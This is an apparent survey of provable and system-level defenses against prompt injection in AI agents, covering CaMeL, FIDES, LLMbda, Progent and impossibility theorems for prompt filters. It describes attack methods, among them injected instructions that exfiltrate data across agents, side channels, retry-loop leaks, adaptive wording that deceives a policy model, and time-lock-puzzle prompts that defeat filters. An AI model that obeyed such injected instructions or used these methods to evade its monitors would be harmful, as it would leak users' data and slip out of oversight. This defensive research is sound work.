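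Some tasks require the planner to learn something from untrusted data, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no, and a policy may let the planner act on the answer because it carries only one bit of information. An attacker can still choose that bit, so a developer who allows this gives attackers limited influence over the planner to make the assistant more useful.

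In the AgentDojo tests by Costa and colleagues, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks off and none with them on. Its security therefore came from the checks, since hiding data in variables did not stop the planner from opening one and following the instructions inside. Hiding data mainly preserved utility. On office tasks, policy checks cut an ordinary agent's completion rate from 75% to 37%, while FIDES completed 59% with the checks on.

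Costa and colleagues also provide a mathematical model of the agent and state that its checked loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take any sequence of actions and let g be its combined effect on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂),

where =_L means that two data stores agree on everything public. In words, when the agent performs the same actions on two stores that differ only in their secrets, the public results are the same.

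The weakness is in the phrase "the same actions". Suppose the agent sends "yes" if Alice's bank balance is high and "no" if it is low. Both words are public, so explicit secrecy holds, but the recipient learns about the balance from which one the agent sends. Garby and colleagues credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem for one fixed agent loop. However, explicit secrecy is weaker than full noninterference, and Costa and colleagues rejected full noninterference as too restrictive.

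### Why noninterference is too strict

Let O(s, a) be everything an attacker observes when the user's secrets are s and the attacker supplies the content a. For a deterministic agent, noninterference requires that

O(s₁, a) = O(s₂, a) for all secrets s₁ and s₂ and all attacker content a.

What the attacker receives must not depend on the secrets, no matter what the attacker sends. This requirement rules out both the messages about Alice's balance and the direct theft of her account number.

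Noninterference rules out much of what people want from an assistant. Dongol gives the example of Alice authorizing an agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an attacker requests one, the reply depends on Alice's private calendar, so the agent violates noninterference even though it did what Alice authorized. Costa and colleagues found that enforcing the property in their system would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

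The traditional solution is declassification, in which someone writes a policy listing the secrets a program may release. An assistant constantly handles new tasks, and each would need its own policy. Even a correct policy specifies only what the agent may release and does not isolate what an injection adds.

### Security relative to an agent that never obeys

Dongol adapted a criterion developed for processors vulnerable to attacks such as Spectre. The adapted criterion compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if the reference agent also has every leak that the real agent has.

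To state this more exactly, let D_A(s₁, s₂) mean that some attacker content makes agent A look different to the attacker when the secrets are s₁ than when they are s₂. Here the secrets include the agent's initial memory. Relative security requires that

if D_real(s₁, s₂), then D_ref(s₁, s₂), for all s₁ and s₂.

The criterion accepts the calendar assistant because it lets the attacker use different content in the two cases. Suppose an email that is not a meeting request contains an instruction to send the calendar, and the model obeys. The attacker learns the calendar, but could have learned it from the reference agent by requesting a meeting. If a different injection makes the agent reveal a private password-reset code, relative security fails, because no email would make the reference agent do so.

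This freedom creates a weakness, which Dongol illustrates with a guessing game. The reference agent accepts one guess at a secret and says whether it is right. An injection makes the real agent reveal the whole secret. The attacker could tell any two possible secrets apart by guessing one of them to the reference agent, so the real agent counts as relatively secure even though it reveals far more in a single run. The real agent fails a stricter version, uniform relative security, which fixes how the attacker's content translates between the two agents before anyone knows the secrets.

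The criterion requires a plan made before the agent reads anything untrusted. In Dongol's framework, a trusted planner writes the plan from the user's request and a trusted interpreter carries it out. The framework assumes that the attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions, which call each instruction produces, and when the model obeys. A theorem that holds for all these choices applies to future models as well as present ones, provided their behavior fits the framework.

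### The two summarizers and the fence theorem

The email summarizer from the first section illustrates the method. Its plan has three commands: read Alice's account number, read an email, and write a summary. The agent starts with two tools, Inbox and Fetch. The fenced version differs from the leaky one only in that it withdraws Fetch, the remedy described earlier.

| Step | What happens | Leaky summarizer | Fenced summarizer |
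|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the account number | Holds Inbox and Fetch | Holds Inbox and Fetch |
| 2 | The agent reads the attacker's email | Holds Inbox and Fetch | Holds Inbox only |
| 3 | The model requests a fetch containing the number | The monitor allows it and the attacker sees the number | The monitor denies it and the attacker sees nothing |
| 4 | The agent writes the summary | Alice sees the summary | Alice sees the summary |

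To show that the leaky version is insecure, Dongol compares two runs with the same email but different account numbers. The attacker receives a different web request in each run. The reference agent never fetches anything, so it looks the same to the attacker in both runs, and the leak comes only from the real agent. In the fenced version, the real agent also looks the same to the attacker in both runs.

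The fence theorem extends the second result from this example to every plan. It has the following conditions:

- At the first read of untrusted content, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction can call.
- No later trusted input gives any of those tools back.
- Each injection is a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. An injected call may contain any secret, but the model cannot decide when to obey by inspecting a secret or the monitor's responses.
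- The attacker sees the contents and order of permitted calls on certain tools, but not their timing or any refused requests.
- The run eventually ends.

Under these conditions, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan says and whichever texts the model obeys. The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent step by step. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injected instructions to obey, so the two agents behave identically. After that read, the monitor denies each injected call without changing its own state or revealing anything to the attacker. The reference agent waits during that step, and then both continue with the plan. Each real run therefore matches a reference run that the attacker cannot distinguish from it, so the proof also establishes the stricter uniform version.

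Dongol proved a version of the theorem for an assistant that runs indefinitely. This version adds the condition that the model cannot keep obeying injected instructions forever. Such an assistant usually needs its tools back for the next task. The theorem still holds if the monitor restores them only when a fresh session begins and clears the model's memory of untrusted content.

The guarantee does not cover utility. When a fence stops a reply that Alice wanted, the reference agent fails in the same way because it has the same monitor, so comparing the two agents does not reveal the loss.

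### Designs that the method refuted

Dongol analyzed 25 small agents, and several plausible defenses failed. In one group, the agent's plan includes a step that locks the sending tool. If the agent reads an untrusted email and then a secret before this step, the model can send the secret before the tool is locked. Locking the tool after the email but before the secret also fails, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session, which the model can send as soon as it has read the email. Only a lock applied before the first untrusted read is secure against every single-call injection.

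User approval can also fail. Suppose Alice approves a reply, and the monitor treats this as permission for one use of the sending tool. The model follows instructions in an earlier email and uses the permission to send her private data. The monitor then blocks Alice's reply because the model has already used the permission. Having Alice approve the exact call, including its text, prevents this, but the timing leak described in the first section remains.

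A limit on the number of messages has a similar flaw. If the agent may send only one message, an injected call can send it before the planned call does. The limit works if the agent sends its planned message before reading anything untrusted. Restoring tools too early can also leak data. In one looping agent, each new report from the user restored the sending tool while the previous email was still in the model's context, and the model sent the new report to the attacker.

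A fence can fail even if it blocks every injected call. Dongol considers a short injected program that runs inside the agent and overwrites a variable with a secret. If the plan later sends that variable, it leaks the secret through a permitted call. Running injected programs in a sandbox that discards their writes prevents this leak, provided the fence also covers their reads and calls.

Dongol proved that spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, does not secure the summarizer with any reversible marking. For any such marking, some possible model would treat the marked text just as another model treats the original. Marking alone therefore does not guarantee security, but experiments are needed to measure how often a real model would obey instructions in the marked text.

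Each refutation also gives developers a test they can try on a real system. The test consists of two secrets, one piece of attacker content, and an observation that differs between the runs.

### What the fence theorem assumes about the software

The theorem applies to a real agent only if its software satisfies seven assumptions that Dongol lists:

- **Trusted execution.** A trusted interpreter runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or change its steps.
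- **Complete mediation.** The model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, which handles one request at a time.
- **Mediated reads.** Untrusted content enters the model's context only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- **Silent denials.** A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see.
- **Limited observation.** The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
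- **Fresh sessions.** A new session removes everything the model retained from untrusted content.
- **Trusted channels.** The attacker cannot write to any source that the system treats as trusted.

These requirements are hard for everyday software to meet. If Alice's email program loads an image from the web when it displays a summary, the attacker may observe the request, which violates the limited observation requirement. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers is not a trusted channel. Dongol also modeled SpAIware, a reported attack in which a web page or document planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory. The instruction returned in later conversations, so a new session was not fresh. The fence theorem applies again if the monitor treats the memory as untrusted content and withdraws the tools whenever the agent loads it.

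The theorem leaves out some problems even when all seven assumptions hold. It concerns leaks, so it does not cover an injection that makes an agent delete Alice's files without revealing anything. It also does not cover systems of several agents, side channels, probabilistic guarantees, or mistakes by the planner. Dongol excludes tool poisoning in general, although an appendix analyzes one reported case. Dongol also excludes tools whose replies depend on the request. An attacker running a search engine, for example, would see the query before choosing what to return.

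The theorem excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along, and this exclusion affects more agents than any other. Such agents, including FIDES, have no plan written before the first untrusted read, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. A company could not apply the theorem to one of them just by adding a fence, and would first have to redesign the agent around a fixed plan.

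### A language whose programs inherit a proof

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, called LLMbda. Its programs can prompt a model, start a separate conversation, clear a conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value has a label, and the interpreter updates the labels at each step, including when a program's choice of action depends on a secret. A developer can build the dual-model design in LLMbda by giving the quarantined model a separate, empty conversation.

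Their main theorem is a form of noninterference that allows for random model outputs and for programs that never finish. Consider two inputs that differ only in data an observer may not see, and let μ and ν be the resulting probabilities of what the observer sees. The theorem guarantees a distribution ω, with total probability at most 1, such that

μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω

for every possible observation. If the program always finishes, μ and ν must be identical. Otherwise they can differ by no more than the average probability of not finishing. If the program fails to finish 2% of the time on each input, for example, the probability of any observation can differ by at most two percentage points. A run that the interpreter stops for violating a policy counts as unfinished, so an attacker may still learn something from whether the agent stops.

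The theorem covers every LLMbda program that does not use the operation for relabeling data, including programs that generate and run new code. It holds whatever the model writes, because generated code inherits the label of the conversation that produced it. It does not cover agents written in Python or any other language.

Strict labels would block many useful tasks, so LLMbda has an operation called endorse, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. An agent might ask a quarantined model to sort an email into one of several fixed categories and then endorse the answer for use as a subject line. A second theorem shows that endorsing data cannot expose secrets, even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The theorem does not guarantee that endorsed data deserves trust, so an agent that endorses payment instructions from a file altered by an attacker may pay the attacker without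 violating it.

A third theorem shows that the interpreter, the program that runs the agent, produces results with the probabilities that the language's definition specifies, provided that the model's replies follow fixed probabilities for each conversation. CaMeL, by contrast, still has no proof that its interpreter tracks labels correctly. Even with this theorem, developers must label the data sources correctly and place checks on the sensitive tools. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their theory simplifies how real tools interact with the outside world by treating all data sources as part of the program.

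### What a proof checker adds

Both sets of theorems were checked with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a theorem only if every step of the proof follows from a set of logical rules. Garby and colleagues used Lean, and Dongol used Isabelle/HOL for a formal development of about 31,600 lines. Machine checking matters for security proofs because they contain many similar cases, and a human reader can easily overlook one that fails.

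Dongol reports generating the Isabelle theorems and proofs with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Isabelle checked every proof, so the use of AI does not weaken them. The greater risk is that a formal statement might mean something different from the English sentence that describes it. Dongol therefore compared each definition and theorem in the paper with its Isabelle counterpart. Garby and colleagues reduced the same risk by generating key definitions and theorem statements in their paper directly from the Lean files.

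A proof checker makes a hidden error in the reasoning very unlikely, but it cannot check the installed system. Isabelle can confirm that the fence theorem follows from its assumptions, but an engineer has to examine Alice's email program to find out whether it loads remote images.

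## Where principled designs have leaked or stopped short

A design can rest on a sound argument and still let an attacker succeed. The documented failures happen for four reasons:

- The implementation departs from the model, so the running software does not behave as the argument assumes.
- The model omits a channel, so information escapes by a route that the argument never considered.
- A label is wrong at its source, so the software applies the right rule to the wrong facts.
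- The harm lies outside the claim, so an attack can succeed without contradicting it.

CaMeL, the dual-model system that tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, has both leaked and stopped short, perhaps partly because researchers have examined it so closely.

### Tags that do not follow the data

CaMeL's policies work only if each value carries the tags of everything that went into it. Garby and colleagues found that when untrusted text is inserted into a longer string, the interpreter tags the result as trusted. A policy that requires trusted data could then accept text an attacker wrote. The researchers suggest this could count as a bug, and a developer could presumably fix it without changing the design. But CaMeL's tagging rules have no formal definition apart from its Python code, which makes such errors hard to find.

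Garby and colleagues also describe a leak that is harder to repair. Suppose a plan sets a public flag to "high" and changes it to "low" only if Alice's bank balance is low. CaMeL tags the flag as secret when the change happens, but if the balance is high, the flag keeps its public tag even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. A later step that depends only on the flag can then send a message to an outsider. CaMeL blocks the direct version, in which the plan tests the balance and sends the message in the same step.

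The failed assumption was that a variable's tag reflects everything that determined its value. CaMeL tracks only the branch that runs, so here it misses the information revealed by an assignment that did not happen. J. S. Fenton described this problem in 1974. Garby and colleagues' agent language, LLMbda, has a noninterference theorem that rules out this kind of flaw in LLMbda's own interpreter.

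### Channels that the policies do not check

CaMeL's creators looked for leaks in their own system and, according to Narisetty and colleagues, demonstrated two working side channels. A side channel lets someone learn a secret from a system's behavior without receiving the secret itself. One relied on an indirect dependency and the other on an error that the attacker triggered. The creators also discussed a timing channel, which their implementation mitigates, and concluded that CaMeL "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks".

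Tallam and Miller explain how such channels work. If a secret determines how many times a program repeats a harmless request, anyone who can count the requests learns the secret. If an error occurs only when a secret meets some condition, whether the error occurs reveals one bit. In both cases the contents of every message may be harmless, so a policy that inspects only those contents would let the leak through.

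Garby and colleagues found a related leak in how CaMeL recovers from failure. CaMeL tracks information inside its interpreter, but an ordinary Python loop around the interpreter retries failed plans. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Most information-flow guarantees, including LLMbda's, allow one bit to leak per run, but the loop can make many attempts, and nothing tracks how much they reveal in total. In principle, n yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2ⁿ values, so 27 are enough to identify an eight-digit account number.

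CaMeL censors the information that passes between attempts, but this gives no formal guarantee. The failed assumption was that the interpreter's boundary enclosed everything that handled secrets. Garby and colleagues avoided the problem in Randori, an agent they wrote in LLMbda, which tests each plan on artificial data. Its failed attempts occur before it accesses the real account, so they cannot reveal anything about that account.

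### Labels that are wrong at the source

Even a perfect interpreter relies on correct labels for incoming data. Narisetty and colleagues consider this labeling step under-specified in every system they surveyed. Most designs trust whatever the user types, so if Alice pastes a paragraph from a web page into her request, the software will treat it as her own words. The deployed form of FIDES, the Microsoft system that labels data by trust and secrecy, treats unlabeled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would block more legitimate work but make a forgotten label less dangerous.

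Uploaded files raise the same difficulty, since the person who uploads a document often did not write it. Tallam and Miller suggest tagging uploaded data separately so that policies could keep it out of irreversible actions unless someone grants an exception.

The best-documented error of this kind occurs when one agent passes content to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. A user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applicants. The coordinator got the data from a database agent, summarized it, and asked a notification agent to send the summary.

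The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address. The instruction did not affect the coordinator or the database agent, because their planners never read the data. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planner read the injected instruction and added a step to email the outside address.

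Peters-Gill and colleagues ran this test without CaMeL's policies to find out whether each agent's plan would stay fixed. A policy requiring a trusted address would probably not have helped, since the attacker's address came in a request that the notification agent trusted. The researchers also proved that in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data alter the system's plan. The proof assumes only that users can ask an agent to call any of its tools and pass the result to another.

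Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for sending trusted instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and another for sending data, which the planner can refer to by name but cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and tags stay with the data when it moves between agents.

They tested this on 949 attack cases with each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. In every attack that succeeded against the separately protected agents, untrusted data had crossed into another agent's instructions. This is good evidence that multi-CaMeL fixes the problem they identified, but weaker evidence that it would stop new attacks, because the test was static and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL.

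On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent separate CaMeL protection lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by only another 3.2. For the two strongest models, these reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Multi-CaMeL does not retry failed plans, so it avoids the leak through the retry loop, but it still has the flaw in tagging branches that do not run. The design covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one parent, not agents that share memory or message one another freely.

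### The two attacks that succeeded against LLMbda

An attack can also succeed when every label is correct. Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking suite, which has 16 user tasks and nine attacks. They ran each of the 144 combinations three times with each of three models, and the attack succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs.

Both failures occurred with GPT-5.2 on the same combination of user task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The software correctly labeled the file as untrusted. Randori's plan then endorsed the contents as trusted, because it could not otherwise have made any payment from the file, and the agent followed the user's instruction using the attacker's payment details.

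Removing the ability to endorse data blocks this attack, but it also prevents the agent from paying a legitimate bill. A label can record where a payment request came from, but it can't show whether the request is legitimate. Without endorsement, Randori completed 30 of 48 ordinary runs with Qwen3.7-plus, down from 36, and 26 with MiMo-v2.5, down from 31. The CaMeL paper reports the same payment case in its own evaluation and places it outside its threat model.

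The system resisted the attack in 1,294 of 1,296 runs, but only 47 of the 144 combinations, or 423 runs, really tested the labels. In the other 97 combinations, the attack required an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, such as a transfer when the user wanted a summary of recent transactions. Separating the planner from the reader generally defeats these attacks without any label checks. Garby and colleagues calculate that even a perfect score on 47 combinations is compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%, at 95% confidence.

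CaMeL's policy checks nearly halved its completed runs, to 18 of 48 with each of GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. Randori, whose checks are always on, completed 36 with GPT-5.2 and 31 with MiMo-v2.5. These comparisons are rough because the suite has only 16 distinct tasks. However, TypeGuard, a system with comparable policies, had a similar loss on AgentDojo's Slack suite, where it dropped from 15 of 21 tasks to 8.

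### Tasks that must act on untrusted content

In many useful tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, untrusted content has to determine what the agent does. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. They call handling such tasks the deepest open problem in the area, because the cleanest defenses keep untrusted data away from the agent's plan.

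A fixed plan can handle the calendar task with a branch that adds the event if the quarantined model identifies a meeting request. The sender then controls both the model's answer, as with a yes-or-no query in FIDES, and the details of the event. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) uses the term "branch steering" for attacks on such choices, in which an attacker alters what the agent observes, such as an image on a web page, so that the agent takes a harmful branch already in the approved plan. The dual-model design still guarantees that no new action enters the plan, but not that the agent takes the right branch.

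That guarantee gives less protection the more possibilities a plan allows for. In tests by Garby and colleagues, one task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policy checks off, CaMeL's privileged model sometimes wrote a plan with a branch for every tool, so that the agent could use whichever tool the file's instructions required. Malicious instructions in the file could then trigger any of those tools, and two attacks succeeded that the separation of models would normally have stopped.

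COBRA, a later design, limits which branches untrusted data can select and which values it can supply, and enforces these limits on the agent's web requests and tool calls. The COBRA paper, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), reports that some problems remain, including channels the system does not support and harmful effects that depend on what a request means.

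Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured how risk varies with the amount a user leaves to outside content. They divided AgentDojo's tasks into three groups and ran the benchmark's standard attack against an undefended agent using GPT-4o-mini:

| What the user specified | ASR |
|---|---|
| The action and all its details | 43.3% |
| The action, but not all its details | 63.9% |
| Neither, leaving the action to the content | 87.5% |

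Several system-level defenses flattened this pattern. On the three models Ma and colleagues focused on, the ASR against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE was at most 11% in every group. Progent and DRIFT derive their limits from the user's request, and when a request doesn't name an action, they often permit only tools that read data. This stops the attacker from changing anything, but it can also stop the agent from doing what the user wanted. When Ma and colleagues adapted the attack to Progent with a fourth model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, it still succeeded in 5 of the 24 cases in the riskiest group.

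The loss of utility becomes severe when more tasks are open-ended. On AgentDyn, a benchmark designed around such tasks, Ma and colleagues found that Progent reduced task completion from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. *AgentDyn* (2026) had reported that most defenses tested with GPT-4o achieved a low ASR by blocking too much. ROPE, which checks where the sensitive parts of each tool call came from, did better, completing 43.3% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 25.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash while keeping ASR below 3%. Ma and several coauthors also created ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

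### Approvals and misleading text

A common way to handle these tasks is to ask the user to approve each doubtful action. Alice can recognize that she never ordered a payment to a stranger, which the system cannot determine from a label. But Narisetty and colleagues point out that an attacker can try to deceive the user who gives approval, and that frequent requests cause fatigue. A user who has approved fifty harmless requests may not read the next one carefully.

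Tallam and Miller propose asking users for approval less often. The agent could read public data after a basic check, but would need a light confirmation to change things within the user's own environment and stronger approval for irreversible or external actions. This would save users' attention for the actions that most need it, although Tallam and Miller do not test the scheme on users. The scheme would not help much with the replaced payment file, since Alice expects a payment and may not know what the original file contained.

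Some injections need no tool call. An attacker can write a document so that the agent's summary misleads the user into sending money herself. CaMeL's stated goals explicitly exclude this harm. A reference monitor cannot prevent it, because the user requested the summary. Tallam and Miller suggest scanning the agent's output for suspicious links and instructions, but this relies on recognizing malicious text, and a scan that catches a crude instruction may still miss a plausible but false summary.

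### The June 2026 retest of Progent

All these failures concern what a design covers. Its protection may also fail against someone who is trying to defeat it. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an adaptive attack, arguing that developers had relied mainly on static benchmarks to support system-level defenses.

In Progent, a language model writes a policy listing the tool calls that the user's task requires, and ordinary software checks every call against the policy. The model can update the policy as the task proceeds. The Progent paper reports that the system cut ASR on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. It also reports that adaptive attacks against the model that updates the policy succeeded between about 0.5% and 4.2% of the time.

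The retest used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to run the agent and write the policies. Progent's creators had used GPT-4o. Narisetty and colleagues took the first eight user tasks from each of AgentDojo's banking, Slack and workspace suites and paired each task with every attack goal in its suite. They left out the travel suite because the small model got stuck in very long loops. They ran the study three times with the same settings.

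Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a harmless step that the user had already authorized. The aim was to persuade the policy model to add the action to the list of permitted calls. The mean ASR over the three runs was as follows:

| Suite | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
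| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced successful attacks about sixfold, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and to 25.8% under the adaptive attack. Nearly all of the loss occurred in the Slack and workspace suites. The defended agent also made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

The adaptive result is weak evidence of robustness because the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, and a real attacker would use whichever works better. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the gentler wording meant to deceive the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey. Choosing the more successful attack for each suite gives a mean ASR of about 4.8%, slightly higher than either attack alone.

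Results varied little between runs, but every run used the same attacks on the same tasks, so this shows only that the measurement is stable. The workspace suite also adds nothing to the comparison, because the small model did not follow the injections there even without a defense. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say their result is consistent with system-level defenses being harder targets but does not prove it. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents on this kind of defense and so has an interest in the result.

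They did not try an attack that uses only actions the policy already permits, or one that uses the model's weights to optimize its wording. The first would be especially informative because it would not need to change the policy.

### Stronger tests of system-level defenses

Ma and colleagues later tested Progent with a more capable attacker on a larger sample of 389 cases. A language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, guided by how often earlier versions had succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 8.2% under the standard attack to 7.7% under the adapted one. It rose from 1.5% to 3.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 2.8% to 4.6% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

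These results support the retest's finding that Progent is fairly hard to break, but they do not show the limit of what an attacker can do. The attacker did not know which defense it faced. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks with a cheaper model managing Progent's policies, then tested them with GPT-4o in that role. They therefore treat their figures as a lower bound.

The adapted attacks made more difference against DRIFT, which also checks tool calls against a plan but uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. DRIFT's attack success rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. CaMeL, which does not depend on such a judgment, stayed below 2% throughout. This suggests that a system-level defense is most vulnerable where it relies on a model to decide what to allow, although the designs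 also differ in other ways.

A simpler software check has also survived a long adaptive test. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker revised its methods over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. It tried more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations and eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defense that held was a filter in the application's code that checked each response before delivering it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter has a much easier task than an agent's reference monitor, because the developer knows in advance which secrets to protect.

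## Proofs that some defenses cannot work

Theory can also be evidence against a defense. An impossibility theorem proves that a class of defenses fails under stated assumptions. It applies to a real product only if the product belongs to that class and the assumptions hold.

### A theorem about prompt filters

Some defenses use a filter that reads each prompt before the model does, as in the GPT-Eliezer proposal. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no such filter can protect certain models if it has much less computing time than the model. An attacker can get harmful answers from these models with prompts that the filter can't distinguish from innocent ones.

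The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that its maker can lock quickly but others can unlock only through a long series of computing steps. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors don't help. In the standard candidate, from 1996, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Cryptographers have long believed that everyone else must do the full work, but no one has proved it.

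Let M be any language model and G a generator that produces a great variety of innocent prompts. A filter F must let nearly all of G's prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything. In outline, the theorem states:

for every M and G, there exist M′ and G′ such that every sufficiently fast F fails.

M′ is a new model that behaves like M on almost all innocent prompts. G′ is a new generator whose prompts resemble G's but hide a harmful request behind a time-lock puzzle. M′ has time to solve the puzzle and then responds as M would to the undisguised request. F has too little time to solve it, and without the solution it has almost no way to tell prompts from G′ and G apart.

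This result is strong in one respect because M′ and G′ are quantified before F. A developer could study both, design a filter specifically to stop them, and still fail.

The theorem covers only very fast filters. If the puzzle takes t steps to solve, the filter must run for far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, a puzzle that takes a trillion steps would defeat only filters limited to well under a million. Commercial filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, but a filter with a tenth of the model's computing time might still run for too many steps for the theorem to cover. Ball and colleagues also proved versions that cover much slower filters, but in these the constructed model holds a secret key that helps the attacker.

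### Some model or this model

The theorem does not show that any particular deployed model is vulnerable. Ball and colleagues designed M′ to look for a puzzle in each prompt, solve it and obey the hidden request, and they acknowledge that this behavior may seem contrived. To condemn the filter on a real assistant, they would have needed to prove a different statement:

for this M, there exists G′ such that every sufficiently fast F fails.

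The theorem establishes that some models defeat all fast filters, but a filter can still work well on a particular model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) blurred this distinction by reporting that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a later version of the work, that one bad model is enough to refute the claim that a filter works with every model. A filter's maker may have no access to the model's weights, so the filter should work whatever model is behind it. This is a good argument against a filter sold for use with any model, but it doesn't apply to a filter that a developer builds and tests for one model.

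Ball and colleagues also cite a precedent for taking contrived weaknesses seriously. In 2016 a thief stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that experts had once considered a theoretical edge case. Researchers have since reported a practical attack, similar to the one in the filter theorem, that worked against several commercial chatbots.

### Filters on the output

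A companion theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, even those with more computing time than the model. Here Ball and colleagues construct the definition of harm as well as the model. An answer counts as harmful if it hides a message that only a very long computation can reveal. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a filter that searches for a known password, and more on one that has to judge the long-term effects of a business plan.

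Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that "resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability". This doesn't follow for defenses that don't judge text. The reference monitor that withdraws Alice's fetch tool needs hardly any computing power, because it never decides whether an email is malicious.

### A theorem about the model's own behavior

An earlier theorem concerns models whose developers rely on training instead of a filter. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behavior, such as politeness. They then describe the model as a mixture:

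P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Suppose P, the probability the model gives to each possible text, is a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model receives a prompt. Training may make α tiny, but a prompt can change the weights, because each sentence typical of P₋ raises the odds in favor of P₋. If each one multiplies the odds by about e^β, then n sentences raise them from about α to about αe^(βn), and P₋ becomes dominant when n exceeds (1/β) log(1/α).

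The theorem guarantees a prompt that lowers the model's average score below γ + ε, where γ is a negative number that P₋'s average score never exceeds. The number of sentences required is

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

Wolf and colleagues estimated that log(1/α) was between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20 for the Llama models they studied. If log(1/α) is 18, the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, a prompt of five sentences would still be enough.

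Common precautions force an attacker to write a longer prompt but don't prevent the attack. Putting instructions to behave well before the user's text increases the required length in proportion to the length of those instructions. Generating n answers and picking the best increases it only in proportion to log n.

This theorem and the filter theorem both seem to imply that attacks will always succeed, but they have different premises:

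| | Ball and colleagues | Wolf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Defense that fails | A filter outside the model | Training that makes bad behavior unlikely but not impossible |
| Models covered | Models constructed for the proof | Any model that fits the mixture |
| Main assumption | Time-lock puzzles exist | A distinguishable ill-behaved component keeps some weight |
| Limit on the defender | The filter has far less computing time than the model | The model's weights are fixed during use |
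| What the attacker needs | A prompt that conceals a puzzle | A sufficiently long prompt |

The theorem by Wolf and colleagues rests on assumptions about language models, not about mathematics as Ball and colleagues' does. It would therefore apply to deployed models if those assumptions held, but it is hard to tell whether they do. Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, but the theorem makes the stronger assumption that one part behaves badly after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the other. If training removed the behavior entirely, α would be zero and the theorem would not apply.

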